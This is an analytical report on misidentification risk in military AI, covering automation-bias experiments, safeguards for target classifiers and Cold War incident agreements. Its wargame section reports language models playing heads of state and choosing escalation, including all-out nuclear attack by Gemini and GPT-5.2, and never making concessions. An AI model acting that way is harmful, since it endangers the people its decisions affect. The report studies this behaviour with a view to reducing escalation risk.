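Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* suggests that the experts responded as they did because they wanted to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine". On this reading, they could forgive the error itself but blamed the rival for deciding, long before the accident, to rely on AI.

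The researchers described the event to the experts as an accident, but a real government would first have to decide whether it was one. Saying that retaliation is deserved is also much easier than ordering it. Finally, the experts were Americans judging American deaths, so their answers may not represent the views of officials in other countries.

In a second experiment, the experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. Together, the results suggest that a government might be cautious about acting on its own AI's warnings but harsh towards a rival whose AI had made a mistake, in which case each side would expect more patience from the other than it was willing to show.

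This caution may depend on how visible the AI is. In two large simulations by Christopher Whyte, reported by the VCU Wilder School, military and policy professionals worked with no AI, with AI as an aid, or with AI that could make decisions. When AI was in charge, they hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. When it was only an aid, they acted much more like people in an ordinary crisis. Since armies mostly introduce AI as an aid, their officers may not feel the doubt that slowed Whyte's players.

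In ChinaTalk's interview *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz says he worries more about generals who trust their dashboards too much than about killer drones. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) examined that kind of trust. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tested in 2025, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then usually offered advice, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answer.

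The cadets changed 6.5% of their answers and the public 11.6%. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been thoroughly tested (8.5% against 4.6%), but whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference to them. In the easier rounds, the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so less often.

Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain the difference, but a simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is barely better than chance. People who recognise an aircraft have less reason to change their minds. The researchers adjusted for individual differences, but comparing two such different groups cannot fully separate good judgement about AI from skill at recognising aircraft. The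 experiment also ended once participants had labelled the aircraft, so it does not show what a cadet would do to an aircraft wrongly marked as hostile.

### Language models as heads of state

Researchers have used language models, which cost less than panels of officers, to play whole countries in wargames. Rivera and colleagues (2024) created a design that others have reused, in which one model plays the leaders of eight countries for 14 days and another describes the consequences. The leaders choose from 27 actions that range from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated at first. Fujimoto and Benz note that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones and that some of the escalation was sudden. They add that Xu and colleagues (2025) found similar results in 12 newer models.

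Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether an ordinary user could make language models escalate less in a wargame. They used one small model, Mistral-7B, and ran the game ten times for each setting, starting from a peaceful situation. They scored actions from −2 points, for steps such as opening peace talks, to 60 points, for a nuclear attack.

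| Setting | Average score per country | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Default, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Short advice on how escalation works | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to balance aims against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The countries took about six nuclear actions across the ten runs at the default setting, and none with the instruction to consider de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They acknowledge that they tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. The second limit matters because a country that surrendered to a real invasion would also get a low score.

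Neither remedy would correct a false report. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely word. The program divides each word's raw score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. If the only options are "wait" and "fire" and "wait" scores 2 points higher, the model picks "fire" 12% of the time at temperature 1 and 2% of the time at 0.5. If a false report of approaching tanks reverses the scores, the model picks "fire" 88% of the time at temperature 1 and 98% at 0.5, so the lower temperature makes the wrong decision more likely.

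These simulations mostly give the players accurate information about what other countries have done. They show how models respond to rivalry, but little about what a model would do if it mistook a convoy for an attack. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) includes a partial exception. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one. The player knew this was an accident, but the rival saw only the action.

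Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and rivals treated them as deliberate. The games averaged about 31 decisions, so even a 5% chance of an accident at each decision would produce at least one accident in about 80% of games. GPT-5.2 chose a smaller nuclear campaign in one game and a final warning in another, but accidents escalated both choices to all-out nuclear war. Both accidents came on the last turn, so the rival never had to decide how to respond.

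Other results suggest that the models would have been poor at calming a crisis after a mistake. They never used any of the eight actions that involved a concession. When one side used nuclear weapons and play continued, the other reduced its violence in only four of 28 cases. Time pressure also seemed to make escalation more likely. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one, although Payne warns that the two groups also had different scenarios.

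In one scenario, the players received intelligence of an imminent nuclear attack, with moderate confidence and significant gaps. Claude held back at first, reasoning that acting on flawed intelligence could start the war it was trying to avoid, while Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. A specific wrong label, such as a convoy marked as tanks, differs from this vague warning because somebody could check it.

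It is also uncertain how much games between AI models reveal about people. War on the Rocks points out that wargames are valuable because they show how and why human players make decisions, and the professional beliefs that players might never mention in an interview. Games between models produce no such evidence. They could still be useful if governments consult the models, and *Computer says, “war”?* (2026) argues that AI is already beginning to influence decisions about going to war.

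A proper test of misidentification would give players a false report and a way to check it that takes time. Researchers would record who checked before acting. Some games would also need true reports, because a test with only false ones would give a perfect score to a player who ignored every warning, even though that player would be defeated in a real attack.

### The dispute over accidental war

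People who consider an AI error more dangerous than a human one point first to speed. If software shortens the time between detection and firing, people have less time to find a mistake, and the other side's software may respond before they find it. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars", in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can follow, among the dangers analysts have proposed.

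They also argue that AI errors are harder to explain because the programs are opaque. An officer who fired at the wrong target can describe what he saw and why he believed it, but a government whose program chose the target may not know the reason, and responsibility may be spread among operators, designers and regulators. The government's explanation will therefore sound evasive even if it is honest.

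The victim must also judge whether the attack was intended, a difficulty that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) raises too. A government that attacked on purpose could blame its software, so that explanation is weak evidence of an accident. If many launchers share a software fault, as ships across the American fleet did, the victim may reasonably take their simultaneous mistakes for a coordinated attack.

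Some research casts doubt on the idea that an error would lead to war. The political scientist Dan Reiter counted 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and judged that only three began because one side struck first in fear of an imminent attack. States usually fight over territory or power, and an accident does not create such an aim. In a later study of technology and deterrence, RAND likewise says that individual technologies can help deterrence fail but are not the prime cause, although it considers combinations of them more dangerous. CSIS concludes that the balance of AI capability between rivals is unlikely to change leaders' views of how risky escalation is.

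Supporters of this view add that a mistaken shot does not commit a government to firing again, since leaders can wait, ask questions and choose a small response. None of the errors in the earlier sections, including the airliner shootdowns and the 1983 alarm, started a new war. A faulty machine may also make it easier for both sides to avoid escalation, because the government that fired can admit a malfunction without admitting aggression, and the victim can accept the explanation without seeming to forgive an enemy commander.

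The historical argument is reassuring, but it rests on few cases. If each serious error had a 26% chance of causing a war, ten errors would still all pass without one about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so ten errors without a war don't rule out a risk that high. Most of the wars in Reiter's count also predate software that could identify targets.

Part of the dispute is over what counts as an accidental war. NDU Press (2023) distinguishes inadvertent escalation from accidental escalation, which follows from an event nobody intended. If a government believes a false report and orders an attack, a historian might not call the result an accidental war because the decision was deliberate, even though a correct identification would have prevented it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts that governments will keep launch decisions for themselves, but argues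 that miscalculation and machine speed could make people more likely to choose war.

The idea of blaming the machine has the weakest support. The drone games do not support it because they concern the loss of a machine, not a death caused by one. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found less forgiveness when AI was involved. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) also found that people held a human more responsible for a decision that turned out badly if the human's teammate was an AI than if it was another person. Those experiments concerned organisations rather than armies, but they suggest that an opponent would still look for an officer to hold responsible.

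### Artillery fire across a border

Suppose two hostile neighbours, A and B, share a quiet border. At 05:00 A's software misidentifies 30 of A's own supply lorries and recovery vehicles as B's armoured vehicles advancing on A's side of the border. At 05:06 A's artillery commander fires across the border at guns and fuel stores that he thinks are supporting the advance. The shells kill 12 of B's soldiers. B has not attacked anyone and does not know about the convoy.

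B's officers see only the shells. They have to consider that a larger attack may follow, and that they could lose their own guns if they wait. At 05:10 they return fire, which A's staff take as confirmation of the advance.

This is poor reasoning, because B would probably shoot back whether or not it had started the fight. Suppose A's staff thought there was a 50% chance that the advance was real, and that B would return fire 90% of the time if it was attacking and 80% of the time if it was only defending itself. The return fire should then raise their estimate only to 53%. If they forget that A fired first, and assume that a peaceful neighbour would open fire only 5% of the time, they will raise it to 95%.

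Fast retaliation can make a mistaken strike worse. If each strike has a 50% chance of provoking another, the exchange will average two strikes, including the first. At 90% it will average ten. With two hours between strikes, a government that meets within an hour can stop the exchange after the first. If automated guns answer every two minutes, an exchange of ten strikes will be over in 18 minutes, probably before either cabinet has met. The argument that speed makes a mistake worse is convincing for these opening minutes, provided that both sides have left their guns on automatic.

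If the firing pauses, the evidence begins to support the second position. The convoy reaches its depot, and no enemy tanks appear. On B's side, no troops follow the shelling across the border, so an invasion looks less likely. Both governments can learn this from their own forces without trusting each other. A false report of an advance starts to look wrong as soon as the expected forces fail to arrive, whereas an outdated label such as the one at Minab can go uncorrected for years.

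B still has 12 dead soldiers. Lin-Greenberg's games suggest that its leaders would feel much more pressure to retaliate than if the shells had destroyed an empty radar post. The survey results suggest that B could become angrier if A announces only that its software failed. A would do better to admit that an officer ordered the fire, explain why, and give the convoy's route and times, which B could compare with its own drone or radar recordings. Such evidence is harder to invent afterwards than an apology, although A might hesitate to reveal how its system works.

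Two governments that did not want war would probably stop after one or two exchanges. The danger would be much greater if the same report arrived during a mobilisation, when B's leaders already expected an attack and took the shelling as its beginning. They might then order a large attack before the convoy reached its depot. Nobody has run this scenario often enough, with people or models, to reliably estimate the probability of either outcome.

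A could reduce the risk without B's agreement. In a game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, and covered by Breaking Defense, the expert players decided that the United States should adopt safety rules for uncrewed vehicles even if China refused or broke them. A could similarly require someone to ask every friendly unit in the area for its position before its gunners fire across the border on a software report alone. The rule would delay A's fire by several minutes in a real invasion, but it would have prevented the firing in this case.

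## Methods for detecting a wrong identification

An allied drone's software scored a recovery vehicle under trees at 0.62 for "tank", and a duty officer entered it as hostile. Several checks can catch a mistake like this. Engineers can test the software before deployment, and the software can flag doubtful images. Staff can ask friendly units where their vehicles are or send a second sensor, and a headquarters can re-examine the reports before it moves its reserve. These checks catch different errors, and the later ones take time that a commander may not have.

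### Testing the scores in advance

A calibration test compares a classifier's scores with the truth. Engineers take images whose contents they know, group them by score and count how often the program was right. Suppose 200 images scored about 0.62 for "tank" and only 90 of them show tanks. The program is right 45% of the time at that score, so it overstates its accuracy by 17 percentage points. The expected calibration error averages these gaps over all the groups and gives larger groups more weight:

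ECE = Σ (images in group / all images) × |share correct − average score|

Temperature scaling is a common repair, and *A Decision-driven Methodology for Designing Uncertainty-aware AI Self-Assessment* (Canal, Leung and colleagues, 2024) recommends it for one of its examples. It divides the raw scores by a number T before the program turns them into probabilities. With T = 2, the recovery vehicle's probabilities of 0.62, 0.30 and 0.08 become 0.49, 0.34 and 0.17. "Tank" is still the top label, but it falls below the unit's threshold of 0.5, so no box marked "tank" appears on the screen. Engineers do this once, and it takes none of the operator's time. However, it also removes the boxes from some real tanks with similarly uncertain scores.

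Distribution shift remains a problem after this fix. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites experiments in which popular methods of estimating uncertainty became significantly less well calibrated on data that differed from the training data.

The meaning of a confidence score also depends on the base rate, the share of vehicles that are tanks. If half of the engineers' test images showed tanks, a well-calibrated score of 0.62 means a 62% chance of a tank, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. In an area where only 2% of vehicles are enemy tanks, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of even, so the chance that the same image shows one is only about 3%. Engineers can adjust the score for this, but only after someone estimates the local base rate.

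Another test shows whether the program uses the vehicle at all. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out the vehicles in radar images and trained a network on what was left. The network still correctly identified 73% of the vehicles in the MSTAR collection from the ground around them. Good programs score about 99% on MSTAR, and guessing would score 10%. The network identified 63% in ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle.

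Seeing the ground made the network less accurate in new places. With whole images, its accuracy was 97% on the scenes it had trained on and 23% on new ones. A network that saw only the vehicle reached 31% on the new scenes. The test takes two extra training runs and would show a buyer that a program relied partly on the ground to identify vehicles, but it can't show which labels on a particular day are wrong.

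### Images unlike the training data

The classifier may not have been trained on this kind of recovery vehicle, and its confidence score often doesn't show this. *OSAD* (2024), a paper on finding aircraft in radar images, cites a study in which most object detectors gave overly high confidence scores when they labeled an unknown object as a known one.

One remedy is to look at the raw scores before the program turns them into percentages. In the missile-launcher example, raw scores of 4.0, 1.5 and 0.5 gave the launcher 90%, and so did 1.0, −1.5 and −2.5, from a view that fitted every category badly. A measure called energy separates the two cases:

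E = −ln(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

A higher energy suggests an unknown object. The energy is about −4.1 for the familiar view and −1.1 for the unfamiliar one. Engineers choose a cut-off, and the program sends any image with a higher energy to a person. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes other methods that researchers have tried on military radar images. Some compare a new image's features with those of the training set, and others measure how badly a program reconstructs the image.

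The whole process takes a fraction of a second. It works best on objects that look like nothing in the training data, such as a farm machine. It works less well on a recovery vehicle built on a tank's hull, which can get a high raw score for "tank" because it looks like one.

Gaps in the reference images cause a related error. Shaya trained a network on 40 types of vehicle from one angle and on 30 of those types from a second angle. The network then had to identify all 40 from the second angle.

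| Gap between the angles | Accuracy when no type had images at the second angle | Accuracy on the ten missing types | Missing types named as one of the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Adding images of the other 30 types made the missing types harder to recognise. The network seems to have learned to classify anything seen from the second angle as one of the 30. It identified those 30 with 69% to 86% accuracy, so a user who tested only them would have seen little sign of the problem.

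Shaya suggests that the program send an image to an analyst whenever its nearest reference image of a candidate vehicle comes from a very different angle. The program can check this without a better network because the radar's angle is always known. The paper is a single-author preprint, and this experiment used civilian vehicles, so the percentages may not apply to tanks.

An enemy can also change a vehicle's radar image on purpose, for example by attaching a few reflectors. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) tested a classifier that estimates its own uncertainty and raises an alarm when it is high. The classifier flagged more than 80% of manipulated MSTAR images, with fewer than 20% false alarms. That false-alarm rate could still give analysts a lot of extra work. If ten of 1,000 images were manipulated and nearly 20% of the rest raised an alarm, analysts would have to examine about 200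 images to find eight manipulated ones.

### Several labels, or none

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of possible labels and a stated error rate. Engineers take labeled images that they did not use for training and record how far the correct label's score falls short of 1 in each. With 99 images and a target error of 10%, they take the 90th smallest shortfall. If it is 0.75, then for each new image the program returns every label that scores at least 0.25. For a vehicle under trees, it might return "tank or recovery vehicle".

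The correct label will be in the set at least 90% of the time, and the method works with any trained classifier. *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification* (2024) states that this guarantee requires exchangeability. Roughly, the new images must be similar enough to the calibration images that shuffling the two together would make no difference. A new theatre of war can break this condition, just as it breaks calibration.

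The 90% target is also an average over all images. If recovery vehicles make up 1% of them, the program could leave out the correct label for every recovery vehicle and still meet the target. Engineers can calibrate the program separately for each type of vehicle, but they need enough images of each.

Tests on civilian images give some idea of how well conformal prediction works. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), the lighting in a photograph of a traffic accident made it look like a fire, and the program returned both labels. The paper recommends that people examine such images. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Instance Segmentation* (2026) applied the method to outlining cars. A set of alternative outlines captured the car 84.3% of the time, compared with 66.1% for the best single setting and a target of 90%.

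A program can also return "I don't know". How confident it should be before it gives an identification depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which Canal and colleagues explain with a game. A player can keep $20, or pay it to open a box that holds either $100 or nothing. She makes a profit of $80 if the box is full and is left with nothing if it is empty, so she should open it if she is more than 25% sure that it is full.

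If a commander considers killing a friendly crew nine times as bad as letting an enemy tank escape, firing is justified only when the probability that the vehicle is an enemy tank is above 0.9. At a score of 0.62, the program should leave the decision to a person. The score has to be accurate mainly near the cut-off. A score of 0.93 when the true probability is 0.85 could lead to an unjustified shot, while a score of 0.62 instead of 0.45 would not change the decision.

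Someone has to examine the images the program leaves unclassified. If it defers 60 of the 1,000 vehicles and each takes five minutes to check, one analyst needs five hours, and the recovery vehicle might not be checked until the end of that time.

### Asking where the friendly vehicles are

An analyst who sees "tank or recovery vehicle" still doesn't know whose it is. The quickest check is to compare the vehicle's location with the reported positions of friendly units, which takes seconds and identifies most friendly vehicles with working trackers. It misses this vehicle because the crew has switched the tracker off, and the allied unit flying the drone may not receive the brigade's positions anyway. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems are little help because ground vehicles seldom carry the transponders that aircraft use. Crews can also fit panels that stand out in a thermal sight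 unless branches cover them.

 

Software should therefore search recent position reports as well as current ones. If a friendly recovery vehicle last reported 200 metres from the trees 20 minutes ago, the officer has good reason to doubt the "tank" identification. A report becomes less useful as it ages. At 30 kilometres an hour, a vehicle could be 10 kilometres away after 20 minutes, and a circle of that radius may contain hundreds of friendly vehicles.

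Someone can radio the brigade to ask whether any unit has a vehicle under those trees. The answer does not depend on what the vehicle looks like or whether its tracker is on, so this is probably the recovery crew's best protection. The check fails if the enemy jams the radio or the brigade has lost track of the crew. The call might also take five minutes, and a real enemy tank could drive away in that time.

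### A second sensor

If nobody can reach the brigade, the staff may send another sensor. They can calculate the value of its report most easily with odds. Of the 1,000 vehicles, 20 are enemy tanks and 980 are not, so the odds that a given vehicle is a tank are 1 to 49. The classifier reports 90% of tanks and 3% of other vehicles as tanks, so a report of a tank multiplies the odds by 0.90 / 0.03, or 30.

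- Before any report: 1 to 49, or 2%
- After one report: 30 to 49, or 38%
- After a second, independent report: 900 to 49, or about 95%

As with the two Patriot batteries near Karbala, the second report changes the odds this much only if the two sensors' errors are independent. If the second sensor just repeats the first, its report multiplies the odds by 1, and the chance stays at 38%. The errors of real sensor pairs are usually partly correlated, so a second report has some effect, but less than if the errors were independent.

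| Second sensor | Repeats a false report | Confirms a real tank | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the tank is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 3% of the time | 90% of the time | 30 | 95% |
| Partly shared errors | 50% | 90% | 1.8 | 52% |
| Same errors | 100% | 100% | 1 | 38% |

A negative result from an independent sensor is also useful, since it lowers the chance that the object is a tank from 38% to about 6%. But a staff that requires two positive reports will confirm only about 16 of the 20 tanks, compared with the 18 that one sensor finds. Getting a second sensor over the trees may also take half an hour, if one is available.

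Mistaking the recovery vehicle for a tank is hard to detect with a second sensor, because the resemblance can mislead both sensors. A second camera records the same tracks and armour under the same branches. A radar works differently, but its software may have been trained on the same narrow range of scenes. Shaya found that a network pretrained on photographs and another pretrained on about 180,000 radar images both relied on the background, and that the radar network relied on it more. Shaya did not count how often the two networks misnamed the same images.

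Engineers could count the false reports the two sensors share before a war. On the 980 harmless vehicles, each sensor makes about 29 false reports. If the errors are independent, the sensors should share about one of them (980 × 0.03 × 0.03). If they share 15, the value of a second report is roughly that shown in the middle row of the table, and officers should know this before they treat the second report as confirmation.

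### Old images and old labels

Software can also compare a new image with an earlier one of the same place and mark what has changed. A drone image from an hour earlier might show the recovery vehicle arriving from the brigade's side of the front. The comparison takes seconds if the earlier image exists. But shadows, snow and growing crops also change images, so an analyst has to check whatever the software marks.

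For buildings, the older image must date from when someone assigned the label. At Minab, the target imagery apparently already showed the school, so comparing it with a newer photograph might have revealed little change. Palantir's later function for Maven instead checks a target's file for contradictions.

An expiry date on each label prompts a review even if nobody has noticed a change at the site. When the date passes, the database marks the label as unconfirmed until an analyst renews it. If 1% of sites change their use each year, a three-year limit keeps the share of outdated labels below about 3%, compared with 18% after 20 years without review. For 10,000 sites, this requires about 3,300 reviews a year, which is roughly one analyst's full-time work at half an hour each. The reviews can detect changes only if the analyst looks at new images before renewing the labels.

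Moving vehicles need much shorter time limits on their labels. The American instruction of 2008 let a hostile land track stand for 24 hours. A two-hour limit would have removed the false label from the recovery vehicle much sooner, but it would also have removed correct labels from tanks that nobody had seen for two hours. Downgrading an expired label to "suspect" is therefore safer than deleting it.

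### The person at the screen

If the vehicle is still marked as a tank after these checks, a person has to notice the mistake. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias can weaken a user's ability to control an AI system.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for automation bias. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person labelled ten aircraft, usually with a chance to change their answer after hearing from an AI or human adviser.

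In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, people changed 23% of their answers after receiving advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with moderate knowledge, and 16% for those who knew most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the differences are modest, and switching was often right.

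The West Point experiment used the same task, and its 702 members of the public came from this sample. Participants compared an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice by eye.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all counted trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
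| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted estimate for trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all counted trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row best shows what happens when the software is wrong. Even in that row, the cadets did about twice as well as the public, and the 95% confidence intervals (4.4% to 12.1%, and 15.0% to 21.3%) do not overlap.

In the last row, both groups appear to have ignored good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and count the Vincennes as an example, because the crew acted against correct data from the ship's computer. But the 44% is puzzling because the cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right, so correct advice should seldom have contradicted them. Either they did much worse under time pressure, or some of the counted "rejections" were trials in which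 the cadet and the AI already agreed.

Participants also gave their own answer before they saw the advice. An officer looking at a drone feed usually sees the image and the label together, which may make the label harder to doubt. A unit could copy the experiment by hiding the label until the analyst has named the vehicle, which would add perhaps ten seconds per image. This would help most when the vehicle is clearly visible. When a recovery vehicle is under branches, an analyst can misidentify it for the same reason the software did, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

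The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software did not alert them. Some of the staff who handled the Minab target may have made this kind of error.

Adjusting the displayed confidence score may also help. Canal and colleagues note that people sometimes make better decisions with a score adjusted to human psychology than with a calibrated one. This could work for an analyst at a screen, but it would mislead the next headquarters if the analyst sent up only the adjusted score.

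### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known reports of hurried human review concern Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham, quoted in Longreads (2024), wrote that officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male, even though they knew that about 10% of the system's choices were errors. Fortune (2024) adds that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, and that its list reportedly included as many as 37,000 people at one point. The accounts came from unnamed intelligence officers, and Fortune could not verify them.

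If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would have removed only the women among them. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about five working weeks, while a half-hour review of each name would take ten people about a year.

The IDF, Israel's armed forces, rejected this account, telling the Guardian in a statement that it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who was one. It said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army could attack, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The statement gives no review times or error rates, so it does not show how closely officers followed these rules.

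Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later Washington Post investigation, they attribute Lavender's use to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* takes the reports more seriously and suggests that automation bias, pressure to approve many targets and fatigue could explain such short reviews.

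These explanations call for different remedies. Training can make analysts more sceptical, but it will not change much if their commanders have decided to accept one error in ten. Longer reviews may not help if the information is bad. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Logs of how long each file stayed open and which evidence the analyst looked at could settle the dispute over review times.

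### Tracing a report to its source

An analyst's doubt about a label does little for the next headquarters if it isn't passed on with the label. The common picture shows the recovery vehicle as "hostile", with no score and no reason. Attaching a record of origin to each label would solve this problem. For this vehicle, the record would contain the original image and its time, all three scores, the software version, the failed search for a friendly tracker, and the name of the officer who chose "hostile". Software can fill in most of the record, so the officer loses only a few seconds.

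A higher headquarters could then see that two symbols came from the same image, or that two agreeing sensors ran the same software. It could also find out how many vehicles the program had examined. Without that number, it could not work out that 47 reports probably mean about 20 tanks.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require logs of this kind, name one person as accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target, and have operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage. The reviews would soon become a formality without a lot of people to do them. If a staff had 200 targets a day, four stages and 15 minutes for each review, the reviews would take 200 hours a day, or 25 eight-hour shifts.

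Before a large decision, a staff can check a sample of reports with much less effort. Suppose the headquarters that is about to move its reserve picks ten of the 47 reports at random. A separate team checks them against fresh images and calls friendly units, without seeing the original labels, and finds that only four reports identified real tanks. If 40 of the 47 reports were right, a sample of ten would contain four or fewer correct reports only about once in 8,000 tries. The commander can safely conclude that fewer than 40 of the reports are right, but a sample this small cannot show whether most of them are false.

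Checking a sample of the reported tanks might take an hour or two, which is reasonable before moving a brigade's reserve but too slow for responding to an incoming missile. The sample also excludes the 953 vehicles that the classifier did not report as tanks, so the team should examine some of those as well to look for tanks it missed.

Suppose the recovery vehicle is one of the ten, and the brigade confirms that it is friendly. The allied unit that reported the track still has to correct it, because other headquarters normally cannot. By then the wrong label may also be in a target list and an estimate of enemy strength. The staff can use a record of origin to find each copy and remove the vehicle from both before anyone fires on it.

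## Agreements and channels for explaining an error

If staff discover that a label was false only after firing on the target, correcting their own map is not enough, because the country they hit has lost soldiers and cannot see the map. Its leaders may decide within hours whether to strike back. Before then, the government that fired has to find out what happened, reach the right people on the other side and convince them that the strike was a mistake.

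Opaque software makes it slower to find out what happened. To rerun a classifier that misidentified a target, investigators need the original image, the scores and the exact version of the program. They may be unable to reproduce the label if a contractor has updated the program or nobody kept the image. Even a successful rerun shows only the score the program gives that image, such as 0.62 for "tank", so the minister who has to telephone the other side still can't explain why the error happened.

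Secrecy makes a government's explanation of an error harder to believe. The records that could prove a mistake also reveal how sharp the camera is, which score triggers a report and what causes the program to misidentify objects. A government may therefore withhold them and offer only an apology, which is little proof that the error was real.

Suppose the victim thinks a mistake and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If honest governments produce records that match the victim's own radar recordings 90% of the time, and lying governments do so 10% of the time, matching records raise the chance of a mistake to 90%. But if secrecy cuts those figures to 40% and 4%, the victim usually receives nothing, which lowers that chance to about 38%. An honest government that keeps its records secret for ordinary reasons will therefore look slightly guilty. Past denials, such as Iran's in 2020 and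 President Trump's over Minab, also make the next explanation harder to believe.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other closely. The Federation of American Scientists describes ships bumping one another, aircraft passing close by, and both making threatening movements. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. The US Navy secretary, John Warner, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea agreement in Moscow in May 1972. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions because they kept the talks practical and out of politics.

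The rules cover behaviour that a captain can see. Ships must avoid collisions, stay out of the other navy's formations and avoid manoeuvring in heavy traffic. Spying ships must keep a safe distance. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and pilots may not practise attacks on them. Each navy normally gives three to five days' warning of dangerous activities at sea. A May 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships.

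These rules reduce misidentification by making harmless ships look less like attackers. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 is a real attack, attackers always aim their guns, and harmless crews aim theirs 20% of the time. Captains will face about 200 false threats in 1,000 encounters. If the rules cut that 20% to 1%, they will face about ten. An aimed gun also becomes a better warning, because the chance that it means an attack rises from 0.5% to about 9%.

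When something went wrong, the navies exchanged information through their attachés in Moscow and Washington, and delegations met every year to review the incidents. An admiral could complain about a reckless captain without either government having to defend the captain in public. Officers on both sides also learned from the meetings whom to contact.

Commonly quoted figures put serious incidents at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in 1982–83. The fall is impressive because relations were very bad by 1983, but the totals depend on what each navy counted as serious, and they cannot separate the agreement's effect from that of other changes in how the fleets operated. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) refers only to the agreement's "perceived success". Other governments evidently thought it worth copying, since European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military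 agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO countries, including the United States, that signed agreements of this kind with Moscow.

The agreement did not prevent deliberate confrontations. In February 1988 Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed. The following year the two countries signed a broader agreement that committed them to resolving incidents between their armed forces quickly and peacefully, and covered accidental entry into each other's territory (United Nations, *Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities*, 1990).

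The United States and China have signed similar agreements, including a maritime consultation agreement in 1998 and rules for air and sea encounters in 2014, but CNAS notes that incidents between them have continued. One plausible reason is that China objects to American forces being near its coast at all, and rules on safe distances cannot settle that dispute. The American and Soviet navies, by contrast, both wanted to sail freely near each other's coasts during the Cold War.

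### The proposal for autonomous systems

In their CNAS paper, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near another country's forces. States would share information about where they planned to deploy such systems in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult when questions arose, possibly over a hotline during an incident. They also suggested marking vehicles to show how autonomous they are and keeping them out of certain areas.

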